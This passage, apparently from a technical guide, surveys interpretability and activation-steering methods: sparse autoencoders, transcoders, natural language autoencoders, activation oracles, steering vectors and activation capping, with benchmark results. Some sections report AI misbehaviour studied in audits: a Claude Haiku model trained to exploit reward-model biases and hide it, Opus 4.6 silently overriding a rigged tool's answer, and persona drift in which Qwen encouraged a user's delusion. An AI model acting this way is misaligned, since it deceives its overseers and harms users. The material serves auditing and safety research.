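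A feature can also stay inactive when the property it represents is present. If the dictionary contains a feature for India, the Asia feature can stay off whenever India comes up, because this leaves one fewer feature active. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how a feature for words starting with S can work for most words but fail on some because more specific features have absorbed them. A user therefore can't conclude from an inactive feature that the property is absent. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, and a probe trained on labelled examples of the property doesn't have it.

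Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that some quality scores stay high even when the feature directions are random and never trained. So a convincing label and a good reconstruction score are weak evidence that the model itself uses a feature; changing the feature and watching the output is a better test.

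### Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope

Most users download dictionaries that someone else has trained. The two large public suites come from companies that also develop the models. Google DeepMind announced SAEs for all sizes of Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Producing them involved training over a trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data, more than 3,000 times the 33 TB that Goodfire saved from Kimi K2 Thinking. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven models. Each group covers every layer of one model at one dictionary size and one value of *k*.

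| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Models | Five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, all but one in base versions |
| Places covered in every layer | Attention output, feed-forward output, residual stream | Residual stream |
| Features per dictionary | 16,000 or 256,000; up to 1 million at four selected layers | 32,000 to 128,000 |
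| Features active at once | 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |

The Qwen team used its suite to diagnose a familiar fault, in which a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt in a mixture of English and Chinese. The team ranked the features by their strength on this answer and found that feature 6159, which corresponds to Chinese text, was highly active. When they subtracted the feature's direction from the residual stream during generation, the Chinese disappeared. This is a single chosen example. It identifies the internal state that produced the Chinese text but doesn't explain why the model entered that state.

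If a model has no public suite, the user has to train a new dictionary. Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers and each of its dictionaries has 65,536 features, so one SAE has about 537 million weights (2 × 4,096 × 65,536). A set for all 36 layers has 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself. With the same proportions, a set for Kimi K3's 93 layers would have about 153 billion. The user would also have to record activations for billions of tokens. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

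Retraining takes less compute when two models are closely related. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for Gemma 3's chat versions by training the base versions' dictionaries further on chat text.

### Tracing features from layer to layer

An SAE shows which features are present at one layer, but not how they came about, which transcoders help to explain. A transcoder has an encoder and decoder like an SAE's, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward part's output vector from its input vector. It therefore replaces the feed-forward part's calculation with one made of labelled features.

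Because every layer adds to the residual stream, a feature's output is still in the stream when later layers read it. If the user holds the attention shares and the rescaling fixed, one feature's direct effect on a later one at the same token is a simple product:

effect = strength of the earlier feature × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder weights)

Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the feature adds 2 to the score of a "Texas" feature in a later layer. An attribution graph collects such effects for one prompt. It links the prompt's tokens to the active features, the features to each other, and the last features to the predicted word. It leaves out links that matter little for the prediction.

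Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, produce smaller graphs. They also take a lot of compute, and Gemma Scope 2 includes them only for its two smallest models.

These graphs treat the attention shares as fixed, so they don't show why a token received information from one place and not another. Transcoders also only approximate the feed-forward parts, so some of the calculation is left in an unlabelled error. It isn't clear that training transcoders is always worthwhile. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are really single neurons. Arora and colleagues used neurons alone to trace how a model answered a question about a city, its state and the state's capital. They changed the model's output by steering the small groups of neurons that encode the steps.

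Users can make attribution graphs for their own prompts with the open-source library circuit-tracer. Lin describes the version on Neuronpedia's website, where a user types a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later. Moving the mouse over a feature shows its label. The user can change how strictly the program removes weak connections, save part of a graph, share it through a link and upload graphs made with other tools. In June 2025, the website could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, a small model.

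### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in May 2026, presents a method that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The method trains two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the describer, gets a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token. It then writes what the activation contains without seeing the original text. The second copy, the rebuilder, computes an activation from the description alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which represents an activation as text instead of as an SAE's list of feature strengths.

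An untrained describer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The describer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the rebuilder learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

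The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In the versions for open models, the describer writes several descriptions of each activation *h*. The rebuilder turns each one into an activation *ĥ*, and the description's score is −|*h* − *ĥ*|². A penalty keeps the describer from drifting too far from the writing it learned in the warm start. The rebuilder trains on the same descriptions at the same time. The researchers measure progress with

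variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

After the warm start, the description typically captures 30% to 40% of the variance. By the end of reinforcement learning, it captured 60% to 80%, which still left 20% to 40% unexplained.

The score doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the score improved. In the finished versions, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

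### Editing a description to change the output

To test whether descriptions capture something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and had the rebuilder turn both versions into activations. They added the difference Δ between the two to the model's own activation at the line break:

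*h*(new) = *h* + α |*h*| Δ / |Δ|

With a large enough steering strength α, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have just made that word more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem by using a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) which implied that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. The edit named no number, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. The setting is fragile,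 and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

### NLAs in audits

The descriptions have helped most in finding explanations that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, and in one case before the message contained any plausible hint of Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers had not. The descriptions thus helped find the cause of a problem similar to the one the Qwen team had removed with a feature.

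In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question and outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

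Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which an AI auditor had to find the motive behind a model's odd behaviour. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive.

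The result depends on the set-up. NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive, although they often mentioned particular biases. When the auditors could search only data from the first training stage, which included the documents from which the model had learned about the biases, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search data from all stages, they mostly looked in the later ones, and the NLA raised their success rate.

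### Versions for open models

Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, each of which reads a single layer. Neuronpedia offers the NLAs for the two largest models in the browser and through an API, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour and 16 tokens per request (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Lin and Chanin also fed SAE features to the describer for Gemma 3 27B and got reasonable labels for some of them, though they don't know why this works.

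Training an NLA for another model takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the describer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation requires generating about 5 million tokens, so users have to choose a few positions to examine.

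### Descriptions that invent details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the descriptions into single claims and compare each with the source text. Across the four released NLAs, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one text, Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the Qwen description gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", among other names. Because the claims were checked only against the text, some unsupported ones may reflect guesses that the model being described was actually making, though this explanation is less convincing for invented names.

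The same descriptions carry a lot of information. A judge that saw only a description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Descriptions can be informative yet false because the training score rewards any wording that helps the rebuilder, whether or not it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares two requirements for a description: it must contain enough to pick out the activation, which is all that reconstruction tests, and it must correctly say what the activation does.

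*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5 7B that was warm-started on implausible statements. This NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. A high figure for variance explained is therefore no reason to believe an NLA's descriptions.

It is unclear whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the rebuilder a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For Gemma 3 12B, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% while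 keeping the descriptions about as useful, but that share is still too high to rely on any single claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes. In their tests, general claims were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that did not. Users can check claims about the text against the text, but they need a separate test, such as editing the activations, to check claims about the model's reasoning.

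### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a user's question about an activation, whereas an NLA gives an open-ended description. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. These included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the recorded tokens. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, far less than training an NLA takes. An oracle trained on the original model also works on fine-tuned versions of that model without further training.

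In one test, models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On models that followed hidden coded instructions, the gain was smaller, from 52% to 59%.

These scores are hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, so a correct answer may reveal nothing that the user couldn't get by reading the text. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction.

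### Explaining ordinary behaviour

Most of these successes come from models in which researchers had planted a secret. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that arose on its own. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An AI agent read such a conversation and estimated whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could also consult SAE features, an NLA or an activation oracle.

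None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B, and changing the agent or the instructions made no difference. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but the NLA's outputs described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Anyone who has the model can answer this kind of question more reliably by running the edited prompt.

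## Steering a model by changing its activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. The Qwen team's removal of stray Chinese text and Anthropic's edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" are both examples. For most steering, a user can find a suitable direction from a small set of examples, without a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder.

### Building and adding a steering vector

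Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe the general approach as choosing a concept, computing a vector for it and adding that vector during generation. Someone who wants more formal answers from a model could do this as follows:

1. Collect formal texts (the positive examples) and casual texts on the same subjects (the negative examples).
2. Run all of them through the model, record the residual stream after one layer, and average it over the tokens of each text.
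3. Subtract the average of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones. The result is the steering vector *v*.
4. Attach a hook to the same layer that replaces each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α moves the activation the other way, here towards casual writing.

Suppose activations had only three numbers. The positive examples give (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), which average (2, 2, 0). The negative examples give (0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), which average (0, 1, 1). The steering vector is the difference, *v* = (2, 1, −1). If the model computes *h* = (1, 0, 2) while writing an answer and α is 0.5, the hook returns

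(1, 0, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 1, −1) = (2, 0.5, 1.5)

The component of an activation *h* along *v* is *h* · *v* divided by the length of *v*, which is √6, or about 2.45. Before steering, *h* · *v* is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. After steering, it is 4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 3, so the component rises from 0 to about 1.22. The part of *h* at right angles to *v* stays the same.

The two sets of examples should differ only in the property the user wants to change. If the formal texts are also longer, *v* will contain some of the direction for length. To study honesty, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used honest and dishonest instructions that were identical except for the closing sentence.

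Steering adds almost no computation to running a model, since it takes one addition per number in the activation. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8 KB at 16 bits each, so users can store and share many of them. They can also make some steering changes permanent by writing them into the weights.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and called this activation addition. GPT-2-XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but continued it with a declaration of love when the love vector was added. The two prompts in a single pair also differ in ways unrelated to the target, so Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Their method is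 close to the procedure above.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

No formula gives the best layer, so users try several. Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers. It had an effect even at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of the model's texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Herbster and colleagues got their best results for honesty around layer 26 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and for compassion at layer 29. When they steered for compassion beyond layer 30, high strengths quickly made the text incoherent.

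Steering probably works better in early-middle and middle layers because the model has by then computed abstract properties such as tone and still has enough layers left to process the change. In the last layers, a vector mostly makes particular words more likely.

The user also decides which tokens to steer. Turner and colleagues steered only the first positions of the prompt, while Rimsky and colleagues steered every position after the prompt. Other researchers steer every token. Steering the prompt can affect the whole answer even if the hook doesn't steer the answer's own tokens, because attention carries information forward from the steered positions. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared steering both the question and the answer with steering the answer alone, and found no substantial difference for personality traits.

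### Why too much strength breaks the text

Strengths from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the size of the change also depends on the length of *v*. Turner and colleagues typically used strengths below 15. Herbster and colleagues scaled their vectors so that a strength of 1 equals the distance between the honest and dishonest averages, which makes the strength easier to interpret.

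*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effects of increasing α in a simplified model and tests the predictions on eleven real ones. As α grows, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. Words related to the target peak later than unrelated words, so there is a range of strengths in which the target dominates but probability is still spread over many words. Past that range, a few words take up nearly all the probability. With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the prompt.

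The cause is the rescaling that the model applies just before it scores the vocabulary. If α is 10 in the worked example, *h*′ is (21, 10, −8), which points in almost the same direction as *v*. Rescaling shrinks this long vector to a standard length, so very little of the original *h* remains. The scores then depend almost entirely on *v* instead of the text, and the model predicts the same few words at every position. Sometimes the most likely token is a punctuation mark, and the output becomes a string of dashes or full stops.

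Even weak steering makes a well-trained model worse at predicting ordinary text, because the model already does this about as well as it can. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that for small strengths the damage grows with α², so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. They suggest raising α until the text breaks down, then searching below that limit for the strongest effect with an acceptable loss of quality. The best α also varies between prompts, so it helps to test several prompts.

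A probe offers a way to calculate the strength for each activation. If the probe computes *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) and the user steers along *w*, the strength that produces a chosen probability *p*\* is

α = (ln(*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)) − *w* · *h* − *b*) / (*w* · *w*)

*RAPTOR* (2026) uses a target probability of 99.99%, for which the logarithm of the odds is 9.2. If *w* · *h* + *b* is −2 and *w* · *w* is 4, α is 2.8. The method can skip layers where the probe is inaccurate. The model's answer may stay the same even when the probe's output reaches 99.99%, since the model may not use what the probe detects.

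### Directions from features and from training

A user who has a sparse autoencoder for the model can steer with a feature's decoder direction, without examples. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) uses features associated with toxic language to make models less toxic. It sets the strength at 0.5 to 2.5 times the highest value the feature reached on test texts, and one version steers only at tokens where the feature is active. Choosing the feature is difficult because its label may not describe its effect on the output. Ostermann and colleagues cite evidence that features steer less well than difference vectors, though better feature selection helps.

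A user can also find the direction by training. Herbster and colleagues used the weights of a probe that separates honest from dishonest answers, but at every layer the probe's weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference of averages. Training makes more difference when it targets the model's behaviour directly. The user keeps the model's weights fixed, adds an adjustable vector at some layer, and trains the vector until the model gives the desired answers. This requires example answers and more computation than subtracting two averages.

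Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering vectors to imitate the effect of a written instruction. They ran the same answer through the model with and without the instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations token by token. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering changes every token by the same amount. Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token:

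*h*′ = *h* + α × max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) × *v*

*w*, *b* and *v* are learned during training. If *w* · *h* + *b* is 1.8 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the method adds 1.8α*v* at the first token and nothing at the second.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on format instructions, such as dividing an answer into sections, with four models of up to 9 billion parameters. Without steering or an instruction, 7–12% of answers had the right format. Steering at one layer with a trained vector raised this to only 11–19% at constant strength, but to 55–66% at token-dependent strength. They fixed α at 1 for both methods, so a better choice of strength might have helped the constant version. Steering at every layer narrowed the gap, with 37–69% for constant strength and 61–72% for token-dependent strength. A single direction also can't encode details such as the number of sections, which 5 of the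 12 instruction types required.

### Changing fewer numbers, or only the angle

Adding *v* changes every number in the activation, including those that have little to do with the target. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) change at most 100 numbers in the whole model. For each number, they count how often it is higher in the positive example of a pair than in the negative one, and keep the most consistent. They then change each of these numbers in proportion to its current value. If a number is higher in 90% of the pairs and α is 1, the method raises it by 90%, such as from 0.5 to 0.95.

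In one experiment, Llama 2 7B answered 70.5% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Steering all 128 numbers in the output of one attention head raised this to 73.7%, and steering just one of them raised it to 74.5%. That one was the best of 32 tried, so part of its advantage may be luck.

Another variant rotates the activation, which keeps its length constant. In the worked example, steering lengthens *h* from 2.24 to 2.55. Rotating *h* by about 29 degrees towards *v* instead gives (1.75, 0.44, 1.32), which has the steered vector's direction but the original length. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls behaviour this way, with the strength set as an angle. Rotation prevents the steered activation from growing without limit, but a large enough rotation still replaces much of what the activation contained.

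### Steering only past a threshold

An answer may already be honest or formal at most of its tokens, and steering those tokens distorts the text for no benefit. Herbster and colleagues therefore measure each activation's component along the steering direction, *c* = *h* · *v* / |*v*|, and leave the activation alone if *c* is above a threshold *m*. Below the threshold, they use one of two rules. The target rule moves *c* to a fixed value *s*, typical of honest answers. The mirror rule reflects *c* across the threshold, to 2*m* − *c*, so activations just below it barely change.

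A third rule, activation capping, raises *c* only as far as the threshold:

*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *m* − *c*) × *v* / |*v*|

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced activation capping to keep a model from drifting out of its usual character. Despite the name, this version sets a minimum rather than a maximum.

In the worked example, the positive examples have an average component of 2.45 and the negative ones 0. With a threshold halfway between them, at 1.22, and a target of 2.45, the rules affect three tokens as follows:

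| Rule | Component 0 becomes | Component 1 becomes | Component 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5*v* everywhere | 1.22 | 2.22 | 3.22 |
| Target rule | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2 |
| Mirror rule | 2.45 | 1.45 | 2 |
| Activation capping | 1.22 | 1.22 | 2 |

The threshold rules leave ordinary text unchanged only if its activations lie above the threshold. In Llama 3.3 70B, the activations for neutral questions lay around or below Herbster and colleagues' honesty threshold, so the target rule changed them too and made the model less capable. The mirror rule reduced its capabilities less. Before using such a rule, a user should check whether activations from everyday prompts lie above the threshold.

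### Steering towards honesty

Honesty is a useful target for steering because a model that answers a question correctly in a neutral setting can still give a false answer under pressure. The MASK benchmark tests for this by prompting a model about the same fact twice, once neutrally and once with pressure to say something false. The neutral answer is taken as the model's belief, and the answer under pressure counts as honest if it agrees with that belief, even if the belief is wrong.

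Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used MASK to test whether it helps to spread the steering over many layers. They recorded activations for prompts that told the model to act honestly or dishonestly, and subtracted each pair at the last token. For each layer, they took the direction along which these differences varied most. The strength at layer *l* follows a bell curve:

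α(*l*) = exp(−(*l* − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here μ is the layer where steering is strongest and σ sets how quickly it fades on either side. If μ is 16 and σ is 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and 0.14 at layers 8 and 24. They compared this with steering at the best single layer they could find. The table gives the honesty scores out of 100.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
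|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Spreading the steering across layers gave the best score for six of the seven models, with gains of 6.5 to 17.2 points over no steering. Single-layer steering made two of the Qwen models less honest, but it did much better than spread steering on Mistral 7B.

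The shape of the curve matters as well as the total strength. Góral and colleagues also tried dividing the same total equally among all layers, dividing it at random, and concentrating it in a block around the best layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, these scored 24.3, 27.6 and 11.9, compared with 38.0 for the bell curve. The differences were smaller on Qwen 2.5 7B, where they scored 31.2, 29.8 and 23.9, compared with 33.9 for the bell curve.

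These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose their settings using a quarter of the questions, then reported scores for the whole benchmark, including those questions. They also relied on a single language model to judge the answers. Even at the best score, 40.7, most answers under pressure were dishonest.

Herbster and colleagues got higher scores with a larger model and a direction built from different material. In their 50 training scenarios, the model had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a program, and the affected user asked about it. On MASK, steering with this direction raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule and 75.5% with the mirror rule. In a game where two impostors win by lying to the other players, steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' share of wins from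 49% to 95% with the target rule and 80% with the mirror rule. The direction was learned from confessions about mistakes at work but also reduced lying in the game, which suggests that it represents something fairly general.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but the models can also play many other characters. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis, that separates the assistant from these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five instructions per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model fully played the part. They then computed the axis by subtracting the average over all the roles from the average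 activation for the model's normal answers.

Steering along this axis changes how readily a model takes on another identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it moderately away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering made models speak in a mystical or theatrical way.

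Models also drift along the axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well, and practical questions moved the model back toward the assistant end. Models far from that end gave harmful answers more often. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's growing delusion that they had discovered a new kind of mind.

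Activation capping prevents this drift by keeping the activation's component along the axis above a floor. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of their recorded responses and applied it in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Capping a single layer had little effect. They then used 1,100 prompts to try to get the models to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, and it did not lower scores on four tests of ability. Given the same user messages as before, the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion.

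The researchers chose the floor and the layers that did best on these same tests, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. They also didn't test mixture-of-experts models or models that reason before answering, types that include most of the strongest open-weight models. Anyone can compare the normal and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B in a demonstration on Neuronpedia. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invite visitors to try to break the capped version, which they say is possible.

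Lu and colleagues built the axis from English text only. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages, using machine translations that no person had checked. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two separate English versions had a similarity of 0.97. Similarity to the English axis was 0.91 for Spanish but only 0.38 for Swahili. Noise explains little of the Swahili result, since two separate Swahili versions had a similarity of 0.89.

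The English floor transferred to other languages less well than the English axis did. The model's normal state lay above that floor only in English, so capping at it would alter ordinary answers in all 30 other languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. The English axis steered the model nearly as well as each language's own axis. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant end, the share of harmful answers differed by only 2.1 percentage points between the English axis and the language's own. A user who caps a model in another language can therefore probably start from the English axis, but has to measure a new floor.

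## How well steering works and what else it changes

Most of the steering results above come from researchers testing their own method on a task they chose. Results are less favorable in benchmarks that run many methods on the same task. In the two broadest, plain prompting is hard to beat, and steering usually also changes behavior it wasn't meant to change.

### AxBench and sparse autoencoders

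In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features for Google's Gemma 2, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as baseball, into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contained the concept (*C*), addressed the instruction (*I*) and was fluent (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

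overall = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that repeats "baseball" and ignores the instruction gets zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

Prompting beat every steering method, and simple methods such as the difference of averages beat sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in activations, and found that methods that detected concepts well did not always steer well.

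In a May 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that sparse autoencoders did badly largely because their features were poorly labelled, a weakness that *AxBench* had acknowledged. They relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted whether the post had the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

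To steer, they set a feature's strength to a fixed value α. If the feature's current strength is *f* and its decoder direction is *d*, this amounts to

*h*′ = *h* + (α − *f*) × *d*

They tried 20 values of α for each feature. On Gemma 2 9B, features matched to tags from several forums scored about as well as LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning, had scored in *AxBench*, though prompting still did better. When they picked 100 features at random and kept the original labels, the scores were about as low as those in *AxBench*. The selected features steered better than the random ones even when both kept their original labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better features.

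In their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen also made the task easier by keeping only concepts for which they had found a good feature, while *AxBench* required each method to handle a fixed list of concepts. Tags are often simpler than automatic labels, and prompting scored higher on them too. LoRA might also have scored higher on tags, but its score came from the original concepts. *AxBench* chose the steering strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all features.

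The reply therefore shows that some features steer well, but users may not find a good feature for the concept they want. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage and think it is more useful for research than for products.

### SteerScope

*AxBench* measured only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, which applies 15 measures to 23 methods, including prompting, fine-tuning, differences of averages, sparse autoencoder features and trained vectors. The paper tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on 500 concepts, using 50 of these for the slower tests. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, each with one answer that included the concept and one that didn't. Most of the steering methods ran at 14 strengths.

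One measure is concept expression, scored from 0 to 2 as in *AxBench*. Eleven cover side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on the choice of examples.

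Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects into a composite by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the results. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on the two-point scale, the loss is 0.2. If accuracy on knowledge questions falls from 70% to 62%, the loss is 0.08. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.28 / 11, or about 0.025. A composite of 0.12 is a substantial loss, equivalent to a drop of 12% of the scale's range on every measure.

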